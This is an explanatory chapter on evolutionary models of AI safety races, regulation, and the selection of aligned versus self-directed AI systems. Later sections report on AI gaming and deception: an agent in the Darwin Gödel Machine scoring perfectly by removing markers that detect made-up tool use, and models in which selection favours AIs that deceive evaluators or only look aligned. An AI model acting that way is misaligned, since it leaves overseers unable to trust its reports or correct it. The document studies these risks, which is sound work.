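In the race between AI developers from the equilibrium model, a firm's payoff depends on its rival, so the growth advantage changes as the population changes. Let *x* be the share of firms that take precautions, and suppose each firm meets a random rival. With the rounded payoffs used earlier, a safe firm earns 50*x* on average, because it earns 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm earns 75(1 − *p*)(1 + *x*), where *p* is again the probability of a setback. The two are equal when

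*x* = 75(1 − *p*)/(50 − 75(1 − *p*))

Safe firms earn more and spread if their share of the population starts above this tipping point, and they die out if it starts below. At a setback probability of 0.7, the tipping point is 82 per cent. At 0.9, it is about 18 per cent. At 0.5, the formula gives 300 per cent, which no population can reach, so safe firms always die out.

The percentages for 0.7 and 0.9 are the same as in the equilibrium model, where they measured how confident a firm had to be that its rival would be careful. They match because a rival drawn at random from a population that is 82 per cent safe is 82 per cent likely to be careful. But the remedies differ, because a credible joint announcement could change what firms in the equilibrium model expect of one another overnight, while firms that only copy would ignore it. A regulator would have to change how enough of the copying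 firms behave.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists strong dependence on starting conditions among the limits of the replicator equation. Under the equation, extrapolating from recent data can also mislead near a tipping point. Suppose each unit of difference in payoff adds one percentage point to a type's yearly growth, the setback probability is 0.7, and 80 per cent of firms start out safe. The safe share falls by only about one percentage point in the first ten years. It takes about 38 years to reach 70 per cent, then about 31 more to reach 10 per cent. The decline speeds up because each firm that gives up precautions makes them less profitable for the rest.

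### Copying in a population of 100

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large, so luck plays no part. Han and colleagues instead model 100 firms. In each step, one firm compares itself with another and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*β*Δ</sup>)

where Δ is how much more the other firm earns and *β* measures how strongly firms respond to the difference. If *β* is zero, the firm decides by the toss of a coin. At their usual value of 0.1, a firm copies a rival that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent. Very occasionally, a firm tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that this is so rare that the new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before anyone experiments again.

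The population is therefore nearly always all safe or all unsafe, and it spends more time in whichever state a lone experimenter can bring about more easily. In a large population, this is the state in which everyone makes the risk-dominant choice, which is the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, a safe firm earns 25 and an unsafe firm earns 112.5(1 − *p*), so safety is risk-dominant when *p* exceeds 0.78. For a speed advantage of *s*, the threshold is 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above this threshold, the tipping point is below half the population.

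| Setback probability | Nash equilibria | Share of safe firms needed at the start | Where 100 imitating firms spend most of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both unsafe | Safety always dies out | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | Both safe, or both unsafe | 82% | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | Both safe, or both unsafe | 43% | Safe |
| 0.9 | Both safe, or both unsafe | 18% | Safe |

Below 0.67, the selection model and the Nash analysis give the same end point, because an unsafe race is the only equilibrium. Between 0.67 and almost 1, there are two equilibria, and the payoff table doesn't determine which one is reached. Imitation leads to the unsafe one up to 0.78 and to the safe one above that.

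Han and colleagues divide the risks into three zones. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, firms do better if all are safe, and imitation keeps them safe. In the dilemma zone, from 0.33 to 0.78, they would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also earns the firms more. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone. A regulator would first have to know which zone a race is in, and Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, accepts that data on the risks and gains are usually missing early in a technology's development.

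The zones also describe where the population spends its time over a very long period, which may not be where it goes next. Suppose the setback probability is 0.8, where imitation favours safety, and *β* is 0.1. If all 100 firms are unsafe and one starts taking precautions, it has less than one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> of converting the rest, by Han and colleagues' formula. A lone unsafe firm in a safe population has an even smaller chance. The firms therefore stay wherever they started, and the starting share predicts the outcome better than risk dominance does. If firms respond more weakly to differences in payoff, with *β* at 0.01, a lone safe firm succeeds about once in 1,200 attempts and a lone unsafe firm about once in 10,000. Risk dominance then becomes a useful guide, provided that firms experiment often.

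The number of firms in each race also matters. With five firms competing for one prize, a safe race is an equilibrium when the setback probability exceeds 0.87, but Han and colleagues find that imitation favours it only above 0.94.

Letting safe firms punish unsafe ones can remove the dilemma zone. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a punishment that slows an unsafe rival and the punisher equally. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both firms, neither wins the prize. Two punishers still earn 50 each, and two unsafe firms still earn 75(1 − *p*), but an unsafe firm no longer profits from meeting a safe one. Safety then becomes risk-dominant when *p* exceeds 0.33. When *p* is 0.5, ordinary safe firms always die out, but punishers survive if they make up more than 43 per cent of the population.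 Real firms would need a lawful way to slow a rival, such as refusing to share technology or reporting misconduct.

### A longer race

These thresholds all assume that the prize is large and close. In a long race without inspections, where firms earn most of their income from ordinary sales, safety is risk-dominant when the risk is above 0.64, rather than 0.78. Above 0.64, safe firms take over in Han and colleagues' simulations of long races, even at risks that would make a short race unsafe.

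Inspections can reverse the dilemma. Suppose the setback probability is 0.42 and inspectors catch an unsafe firm in 30 per cent of rounds, so that it loses that round's sales to a careful rival. Two safe firms earn 1 each per round. A firm that skips precautions while its rival takes them earns 0.97, so it has no reason to skip them. If both firms skip them, each earns 1.06. Selection now favours safety, although both firms would earn more without it. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

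As with the innovation zone, they count only the competitors' earnings. In this example, the two firms together would gain 0.12 a round and have 0.84 setbacks on average, whereas two safe firms would have none.

Han and colleagues also include conditional firms, which take precautions in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, they do no better than other safe firms, because losing the first round means losing the whole prize. In a long race without inspections, selection favours them over unsafe firms once *p* exceeds 0.25. But the payoff formula leaves out a conditional firm's risk of setbacks, even when the firm skips precautions for nearly the whole race. If the firm ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5, so the case for relying on firms to discipline one another is weaker than it appears from the published threshold.

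### When selection leads to an equilibrium

The two kinds of model agree on where the race can end, which is an instance of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. In Szabó and Fáth's statement of the theorem for the replicator equation, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, so a population there does not change. A strict equilibrium, in which anyone who switched alone would do worse, attracts populations that start nearby. Any stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* adds that if every type is present at the start and the population settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.

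An unstable rest point may not be an equilibrium. At a setback probability of 0.5, for example, a population of safe firms stays safe because there are no unsafe firms to copy, even though any one firm would gain by skipping precautions. A modeller who sees that a market's practices aren't changing therefore cannot tell from that alone whether they are best replies or whether no firm has yet tried the alternative.

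The last result also applies only if the population settles at a rest point. A single population with two types always does, because the share of one type can only rise or fall until it reaches one. With more types, the shares may keep cycling. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) constructs a game with a single Nash equilibrium in which the replicator equation can lead to a cycle that stays away from it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games no rule of adjustment always leads to Nash equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), that proof uses the strictest definition of convergence and an unusual game with three choices for each player. The proof rules out a general guarantee of convergence, but gives no reason to expect that a race with two choices will fail to converge.

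Two populations that respond to each other can cycle even when each has only two types. Suppose lenders do better with light review only when auditors are lax, and auditors do better with strict auditing only when many lenders review lightly. Lax auditing leads to light review, which leads to strict auditing, which leads to heavy review, which leads back to lax auditing. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) states that when each group evolves separately under the replicator equation, only strict equilibria attract nearby populations. This game has none, so the market never settles. An equilibrium model would give a constant mixture of strict and lax auditing, and would leave out the periods when most lenders review lightly and most auditors are lax.

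*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies both methods to one model of AI oversight. AI companies compete in the race described above, and private regulators inspect them. Good inspection costs a regulator 1 per company. In one payment scheme, the government pays the regulator 1.2 per company but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. Companies see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to be safe.

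A regulator that reasons ahead invests in good inspection when it expects companies to be unsafe otherwise. It then earns 0.2, whereas a lax regulator would lose its payment and earn nothing. The equilibrium is therefore good inspection and safe companies. When Bova and colleagues let both groups imitate their more successful peers, many regulators invest, but not all. As long as inspection is good, companies that are always safe behave the same as companies that are safe only under a good regulator, so always-safe companies can become common by chance. Once they are common, a lax regulator keeps its whole payment of 1.2, while a good one still earns 0.2. Regulators then cut back on inspection, and unsafe companies reappear.

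The imitation model thus includes a way for oversight to decay after a period without incidents, which the equilibrium of the same game leaves out. But if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, both methods predict that regulators will not invest in good inspection, because it would leave them nobody to catch.

For a forecast over a few decades, the path matters more than the end point, because even where selection leads to an equilibrium, it may take too long to get there. A market that will take 184 years to reach light review will not be at that equilibrium during the next 20. Where a stable mixture exists, Traulsen and Hauert note that the time until chance eliminates one type grows exponentially with population size.

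### Does competition make firms act as if they calculated?

Economists have argued since 1950 over whether competition lets them predict the equilibrium without modelling the path to it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit, since firms facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice would do so. He treated the economy as a system that adopts some of the practices firms try. In his best-known illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road will have traffic, even though no traveller has calculated anything. If someone moves the stations to another road, the traffic moves there too, without any traveller changing course.

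Alchian wrote that "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, 2023). By this test, the firms that survive are the best of those that tried, but they may be far from the best possible.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that firms that did not come close to maximising their returns would be unlikely to stay in business for long, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised. If he is right, a modeller can use a payoff table to predict what competition does even to firms that never think about their rivals. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian similarly, as permitting economists to model firms as rational even though they are not. *One analogy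 can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early work, finds that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim his essay as support.

Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that this argument needs a theory of how selection works. Selection favors successful habits only if firms keep them long enough to profit from them and then expand. It also acts only on how firms behave in the conditions they meet. A lender whose review practice suits years of economic growth may do badly in the first recession, and its survival up to then doesn't show that it would respond well.

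In papers from 1992 onward, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied what financial markets select for. Among investors who save at the same rate, those who maximise the long-run growth of their wealth come to dominate, and an investor who rationally pursues some other goal can lose out to one who is less rational. They later showed that when people can trade insurance against every possible event, markets favour those with accurate beliefs among equally patient investors. When some of that insurance is missing, investors with accurate beliefs need not win.

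A strategy with a higher average profit can grow more slowly in the long run. Suppose a risky lender's capital grows by 60 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 50 per cent in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its average return is 5 per cent a year, while a careful lender earns a steady 3 per cent. But after one good year and one bad year, the risky lender has 80 per cent of its original capital (1.6 × 0.5), and the careful lender has about 106 per cent.

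Which type of lender spreads depends on whether the risky lenders' bad years coincide. If there are many risky lenders of similar size whose bad years come at different times, their combined capital grows by about 5 per cent a year and they gain on the careful ones. If they all use the same loan software and it fails for all of them at once, their combined capital shrinks as a single lender's would. A payoff table that lists only average profits would be the same in both cases.

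Friedman's shortcut also fails where firms succeed by harming others more than themselves, as in the version of Alexander's lake where pollution spreads by copying although it is nobody's best reply. But the shortcut gives the right end point for the lenders, because light review is both the best reply and the faster-growing practice. A modeller can check whether the shortcut works for any payoff table by asking whether the choice that earns an actor the most also leaves it ahead of its rivals.

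### Do AI developers copy one another?

A few companies with large research budgets lead AI development, and they may not choose their safety practices by copying. Bova and colleagues raise this doubt about their own model in a footnote. They write that large companies, including those that build large language models, may look further ahead and behave more rationally than small ones, and so may be less likely to learn by imitation.

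They offer several reasons for using imitation anyway. Companies are uncertain what a new technology is worth, and regulators are uncertain how hard it is to evaluate, so both are likely to experiment and copy whoever does well. Even if few companies can afford to work at the frontier, AI has many applications that companies may want to pursue. The mathematics is also closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what has earned rewards, and to simulations with many interacting agents. They call the method "a useful first approximation".

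The argument from uncertainty is the best of these. It is essentially Alchian's, and it fits practices that companies can try repeatedly, such as how long to test a model before each release, but it fits a race for one decisive prize badly. In Han and colleagues' model, firms compare average payoffs, which a real firm could learn only by watching many races end. The relation to reinforcement learning makes the model convenient to analyse, but it is little evidence of how company boards decide.

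The prediction depends on what firms can see of one another. At a setback probability of 0.9, an unsafe firm earns about 15 on average against a safe rival that earns 0.6 from its remaining sales. A firm that knew these averages would copy the unsafe one. But in nine races out of ten, the unsafe firm has a setback and ends up with nothing, so a firm that had watched a single race would probably copy the safe one. A firm that looked before any setback would see only that the unsafe firm was ahead.

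The outcome also depends on whom firms compare themselves with. In the replicator equation, safe firms benefit from what they earn against each other. Veller and Rajpaul (2018), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, study a rule in which each member of the population competes with one rival, and the next generation copies one of the two with a probability proportional to its payoff. Under this rule, a type's payoff against its own kind makes no difference. If firms used it with the average payoffs at a setback probability of 0.9, the share of safe firms would fall from 90 per cent to about 7 per cent in five generations. Under the replicator equation, the same population would become entirely safe.

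The number of firms matters for a similar reason. Han and colleagues use 100 firms, and Bova and colleagues use 50 companies and 50 regulators. Traulsen and Hauert give an exact condition for smaller populations. With the race payoffs, imitation favours safety when the probability of a setback exceeds 0.78 among 100 firms, 0.81 among ten and 0.85 among five. With two firms, imitation never favours safety, because when one is safe and the other is not, the unsafe firm always earns more on average. The 50 that each firm would earn if both were safe doesn't affect that comparison.

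For two leading developers at a setback probability of 0.9, the result depends on which decision rule the modeller gives them. If they calculate, they can keep the race safe as long as each thinks the other is at least 18 per cent likely to be careful. If they copy whoever earns more on average, with *β* at 0.1, and one of them tries skipping precautions, both end up unsafe about four times in five. A modeller who has no evidence on how developers decide should run the model under both rules, and should not attribute a result to competition itself if it appears under only one. Laboratory versions of the race provide some evidence, at least on how people behave when they can see a rival's progress.

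## Modelling the evolution of alignment and human control

The competitors in the race models are firms, but a selection model can also treat AI systems as the competitors. Hendrycks did this informally, and Cowen wanted to see it done formally. The most detailed attempt so far is *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 draft by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT. They ask when AI systems that help people will outgrow AI systems that only multiply, and whether people can coexist with the AI systems that result.

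### Alignment as insurance

AI in this model comes in lineages, such as a family of models that share weights and data centres. A lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance is either aligned, spending a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, or self-directed, spending everything on producing more instances. A lineage passes on the probability that each of its instances is aligned, which Lo and Zhao call the lineage's aligned share. If the share is 0.2, about a fifth of the lineage's instances are aligned in each generation. "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, not its goals.

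So far in the model, alignment has only been a disadvantage, but it can help instances recover from shared failures. With probability *p*, a shock such as a breakdown of common infrastructure hits every instance at once, and they must be restored before they can multiply again. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. When *s* is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind. A lineage may also have some ability to restore itself.

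For example, an outage might take down several vendors' loan software at once. Lenders have a limited number of engineers, so they first rebuild the software that served them well before the outage.

Selection can favour alignment in this model, even though alignment uses up resources in most generations, because one disastrous generation can cancel a long period of fast growth, as bad years did for the risky lender. Suppose a shock occurs in one generation out of 50 (*p* = 0.02), alignment uses a tenth of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.1), people target perfectly, and no lineage can restore itself. The table shows how five lineages grow over 49 normal generations and one shock. Growth is measured relative to that of a fully self-directed lineage in normal generations and a fully restored lineage in the shock, each set to 1.

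| Aligned share | After 49 normal generations | Multiplied in the shock by | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |

The self-directed lineage is the largest until the shock wipes it out. The fully aligned lineage survives intact but has already fallen far behind. The lineage with an aligned share of 0.2 ends up the largest.

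Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so its logarithms add. Over a long run, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which comes to outnumber the rest. The self-directed lineage is outnumbered even though its arithmetic mean growth is higher, at 0.98 per generation in the table's units against 0.96 for the lineage with an aligned share of 0.2.

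The advantage in a shock depends entirely on targeting. Suppose people restored all instances with equal probability, and aligned instances made people so much richer that they could restore twice as many. Every lineage would gain equally, including those that had contributed nothing, but the lineage with an aligned share of 0.2 would still grow 2 per cent less in each normal generation. Lo and Zhao prove that selection then favours an aligned share of zero. The aligned lineage is like a farmer who pays for a filter that cleans the lake for everybody. AI systems may depend on people completely, but selection favours helpful behaviour only if people direct their help to the systems that helped them.

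### How accurate the targeting has to be

If people restore instances after shocks but give no rewards in normal times, the aligned share that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

where *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means a share of zero, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The ratio *p*/*c* is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost. The part containing 1 − *s* subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the part containing *h* subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.1, the formula gives these aligned shares:

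| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without self-restoration, targeting must be more than about 85.5 per cent accurate for any alignment to survive. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once self-restoration reaches about 20 per cent of human capacity, so a lineage can stop helping people while they still supply most of its restoration.

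Unlike restoration, rewards in normal times can make selection favour full alignment even if shocks are very rare. If people give every aligned instance, and no others, extra data or computing worth 5 per cent of its normal output, the aligned share that selection favours doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. At 10 per cent, the reward fully offsets the disadvantage of being aligned, and selection favours full alignment.

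Selection can also eliminate a lineage's dependence on people. With perfect targeting, a lineage that devotes a tenth of its output to alignment receives full human restoration. If devoting the same tenth to its own backups would give it more restoration than humans provide, selection would replace alignment with backups entirely. The change is abrupt because the lineage gains nothing from keeping the less productive form of insurance.

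Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect if people can restore only a limited number of them. At a self-restoration of 10 per cent, doubling the number of instances halves the human help available to each, and the aligned share drops from 0.10 to almost nothing, even though the technology and the accuracy of targeting have not changed. The loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help.

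The intermediate shares in the table assume that instances of a lineage choose separately, so a fifth of them can be aligned while the rest are not. This may not hold for AI, because copies of one model in similar situations may well all do the same thing. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that all instances of a lineage act alike, and selection then favours either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the figures above, their formula predicts full alignment for a lineage that cannot restore itself, but none for one whose self-restoration exceeds 0.6 per cent of human capacity. That limit was about 20 per cent with separate choices.

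### Will people keep targeting?

Telling aligned systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and the people who make the effort share the benefits with those who don't. Lo and Zhao therefore let selection act on people as well. In their model, some people make the effort to direct their help to aligned systems, while others help at random. If both groups benefit equally from alignment, those who help at random grow faster because they avoid the effort, so targeting dies out and alignment disappears with it.

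If people who target keep part of the benefit, targeting can survive, but only if enough people do it at the start. With *p* at 0.02, *c* at 0.1 and no self-restoration, more than 71 per cent of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any alignment. Below that level, targeting takes effort and brings no return, while above it each additional person who targets increases alignment and makes targeting more worthwhile for the others. The benefit also grows with the amount of AI activity, so the result can depend on whether AI becomes important before targeting has died out.

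Inheritance over human generations poorly describes how societies evaluate AI, since a government can hire evaluators within a year and dismiss them as quickly. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on how people acquire their habits. A lender that pays to test loan software before restoring it also improves the software its rivals use. Accurate targeting, like domestication, benefits whoever does the selecting, so rejected loan applicants might gain nothing from it.

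### Is the alignment enough?

Even where selection favours some alignment, it may favour too little for people to survive. To study this, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human population growth. The population has a natural growth rate, which aligned activity raises and self-directed activity lowers. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

People then need the aligned share to exceed a threshold, which is *H*/(*H* + *G*) if there is no limit to AI's influence, where *H* is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity and *G* is the gain from a unit of aligned activity. If *H* and *G* are equal, at least half of all AI activity has to be aligned. With the aligned share of 0.10 from the earlier example, the gain would have to be almost nine times the harm. If the share stays too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population shrinks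 to zero.

The formula for the aligned share follows from the assumptions about costs, shocks and restoration. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used language models to derive several of their results, but a reader can check this one by trying other shares in the table of 49 normal generations. The prediction of human decline also depends on an assumption, built into the equation for human growth, that self-directed activity harms people. An instance that spends all its resources on copying itself might take energy and land that people need, or it might not affect people. If AI's influence has a limit and the harm is small enough, the human population keeps growing even with no alignment.

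The model also measures how well people fare by the size of their population. Population growth would therefore count as success even if people lost every means of correcting the systems they depend on.

AI's complete dependence on people protects them. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer systems, so shocks reduce the amount of AI and its harm declines before people disappear. If AI can restore itself enough to grow without people, growth or decline in the human population can reinforce itself. More people can restore more systems, which favours alignment and helps the population grow further, and a falling population can have the opposite effect.

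Chance can determine whether the outcome is good for people. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and parameters, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases. Lo and Zhao describe a run with five shocks in the first human generation that ended well for people, and a run with a single shock that ended badly. The extra shocks held AI back long enough for human growth to strengthen alignment. This path dependence comes from the timing of accidents, not from any decision.

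These population results also assume that AI always has the aligned share that maximises its growth at that moment, although selection would take time to produce that share. The coexistence model therefore adjusts the share instantly, as an equilibrium model would, and its dates are no more reliable than an equilibrium model's.

Nobody has measured the model's parameters, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from wide illustrative ranges, using a version with no rewards, no self-restoration and no limit to AI's influence. The aligned share exceeded the required level in 2.4 per cent of them. When they assumed more frequent shocks, cheaper alignment, more accurate targeting and a lower requirement together, it exceeded that level in 99.7 per cent. They warn against reading either figure as a probability of survival, since both depend on the ranges they chose.

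### Penalties, and what happens when they end

For now, people can influence AI more directly by deciding which systems to deploy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of successors of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. If evaluators made no mistakes and no instance could avoid evaluation, any penalty larger than the reduction in successors caused by alignment would make alignment spread faster than self-direction.

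Real evaluators sometimes penalise systems that help people and miss some that don't. A weak penalty leaves self-direction advantageous. A very strong one hurts helpful systems that evaluators misjudge, and selection then favours systems that only look aligned or that spread through channels people don't control. Real compliance grows fastest only at penalties between these extremes, and no such penalty exists if evaluation is poor enough or looking aligned is easy enough. So a regulator who sees violations fall after raising a penalty still needs independent evidence of how the systems behave.

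Once control ends, how much alignment survives depends on the remaining incentives. Suppose people then help aligned and self-directed AIs alike, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations. If full alignment reduces fitness by 5 per cent per AI generation, the size of an aligned lineage relative to a self-directed rival falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value within one human generation. If it reduces fitness by 10 per cent, the ratio falls to less than 1 per cent of its initial value.

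If people keep targeting their help, alignment erodes more slowly and stops at the share that selection favours. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or above through the first human generation, so a check 25 years after control ended would have found AI still mostly aligned. Over 12 to 45 human generations, the share got close to its long-run values of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The lowest of these was below the share that people needed to survive.

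People can control AI only if they can judge it and manage without it. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the insurance argument to this ability. People who stay independent of AI have fewer offspring in normal times, but when AI fails, those who rely on it have none. Selection favours an independent share of the population equal to the probability that AI fails divided by the fraction by which independence reduces offspring in normal times.

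The lenders are a less drastic example. Suppose lending groups keep staff who can assess loans without software at some of their branches. These branches grow 30 per cent less, but the others close when the software fails. If it fails in 3 per cent of years, the groups that grow fastest keep these staff at a tenth of their branches. If vendors cut the failure rate to 1 per cent, the fastest-growing groups keep them at about one branch in 30. Better software leaves fewer people who could correct it, even though no manager has decided to give up control and every group keeps the number of staff that best suits its own growth.

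Lo and Zhao assume that the penalty people can impose on AI shrinks in proportion to the share of people who stay independent. This is a guess, since a small, well-placed group of experts might be enough to impose it. Still, this short appendix describes a gradual loss of human control better than their main model does. It requires no harmful AI, and it makes the testable prediction that organisations give up their manual skills as automated systems become more reliable.

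### AIs that design their successors

Selection in Lo and Zhao's model changes how common each lineage is, but a lineage never changes its behaviour. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London models AIs that design their own successors. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and a lineage may never return to an earlier design, so Harris represents all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, which is the program's fitness, while the program determines how those successors are designed.

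Fitness need not rise in this setting. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection part cannot be negative, because fitter individuals by definition leave more successors. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. But the other part of the equation, the difference between successors and their parents, can be large and negative. The simplest case is a tree without branches, in which each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. There are then no alternatives to select from, and fitness can fall to zero.

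A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A triples in number at once, but its descendants only replace themselves. Program B only replaces itself at first, but its descendants multiply by 1.5 in every generation. B's lineage overtakes A's in the fourth generation. Harris measures this success by the average growth factor over all generations, and shows that a less fit design can be a necessary step towards a more successful one.

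Harris proves that average fitness climbs to the highest level the tree allows if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only further locked copies. Ordinary copies do not guarantee this result, because their own successors may be worse. If each program has a one-in-ten chance of passing on its fitness, only one in 1,000 of its descendants three generations later is sure to have it. With locking, the figure stays at one in ten, so the population never loses the best designs it has found.

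A developer that stores an old model and can run it again has something like a locked copy. Harris assumes that a program's fitness never changes, but customers may abandon a stored model as soon as a rival improves. The theorem therefore applies better to selection by a fixed standard, such as a test that stays the same for years, than to a market.

High fitness helps people only if the fittest programs are good for them. If fitness has a limit, locking holds, and no program can do unlimited damage, the expected benefit to people settles at whatever the fittest programs provide. But if a single rare program could cause a catastrophe, the expected benefit may collapse even though almost all other programs are close to maximum fitness.

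Deception creates a further gap between fitness and benefit. Harris concludes that evolution will select for both capability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness a program gets from its real capability. For example, if capability can get a program up to 6 units of computing and deception up to 3 more, the fittest program maximizes both and gets 9. The conclusion need not hold if becoming more deceptive makes a program less capable, and it loses more computing as a result than it gains from the deception.

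Harris suggests that allocating computing by objective criteria, such as success at a well-defined computational task, may help because there is then no human judge to deceive. But like the contracts Cowen proposed, such criteria cover only what someone can measure, and lenders have no test of whether their staff will, in five years, still be able to overrule a program.

### Selection by test score

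Selecting AI models by their test scores can also spread harmful traits through a population, even when nobody designs the models to deceive. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment test score and a true value to the world, and a belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with high scores are more likely to supply the next generation, and a belief's true value has no effect on whether it spreads.

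No beliefs are deceptive if scores and values match perfectly. If they are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs should be deceptive at the start, and on average about 35 per cent were deceptive at the end. Selecting more strongly for high scores mostly made the population settle sooner and changed the final share of deceptive beliefs very little.

In a more varied version, beliefs come from a helpful, a neutral or a deceptive group. When only a tenth came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 per cent of the final population. Part of that increase may be due to how beliefs were classified, since the neutral group averages only slightly above zero on both measures and some of its beliefs probably met the definition of deceptive from the beginning.

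Eicher then tried several remedies. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's true value when made alone. Making scores track true value more closely cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which a company that uses benchmark results to sell its products might not accept. Only combining both changes with random variation in beliefs achieved all three goals of reducing deception (by 8.7 points), raising true value and keeping scores at their old level. Because Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

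Selection can reward deception in the simulation, as in Harris's model, but this is weak support because both models assume that evaluators reward something other than what people want. No customer in the simulation notices harm and switches to another model, as some real customers would. Beliefs are also independent of one another and have fixed values. The results are more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how much deception to expect.

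### How quickly behaviour can change

Evolution can go much faster than the replicator equation suggests if the types themselves improve. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three processes. Darwinian adaptation relies on selection alone. Lamarckian adaptation adds learning that parents pass on to their successors. In agent-directed adaptation, an AI also creates variants of itself in each generation and keeps the one that an evaluator rates best.

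In their numerical example, a lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between two actions in the right proportion. A change in the environment shifts that proportion from 40:60 to 60:40. One member in 10,000 already follows the new proportion. The table gives the average number of generations the population takes to recover 99 per cent of the lost growth.

| Process | Generations |
|---|---|
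| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow here mainly because the well-adapted type starts out so rare, and learning does not depend on that type spreading. Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap in each generation. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction, which makes searching look better than it would if some variants were failures. Even so, a modeller who assumes that AI systems change only by replacing one another could overestimate the time available by a factor of 20.

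Faster adaptation does not help if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the best proportion is 60:40 but the evaluator rates 55:45 highest. The AI approaches 55:45 as fast as it would have approached 60:40, and its ratings keep improving as it does. Additional variants get it there sooner. Similarly, one of the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

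Selection can eventually correct such a mistake if another lineage already behaves correctly, because growth depends on the environment and not on the evaluator's opinion. But a lineage at 60:40 grows only about half a per cent faster per generation than one at 55:45, so if it started as one member in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to make up half of the population.

In this model, the right behaviour is the one that grows fastest. Suppose evaluators reward loan programs for referring difficult cases to human reviewers, but lenders prefer to buy programs that refer fewer. By the model's definition, the evaluators have the wrong target, and referring cases to people is an error that selection slowly corrects.

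## Representing gradual loss that is hard to reverse

In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment fades once people stop enforcing it. It might return just as readily if they started again, because neither a payoff table nor the replicator equation makes a loss permanent by itself. A game in which each actor chooses once has no earlier choices to affect the result, and selection with a fixed advantage leads to the same result from any starting mixture of types. That is why a large enough fee reversed the outcome in both kinds of model under the lenders' original payoffs.

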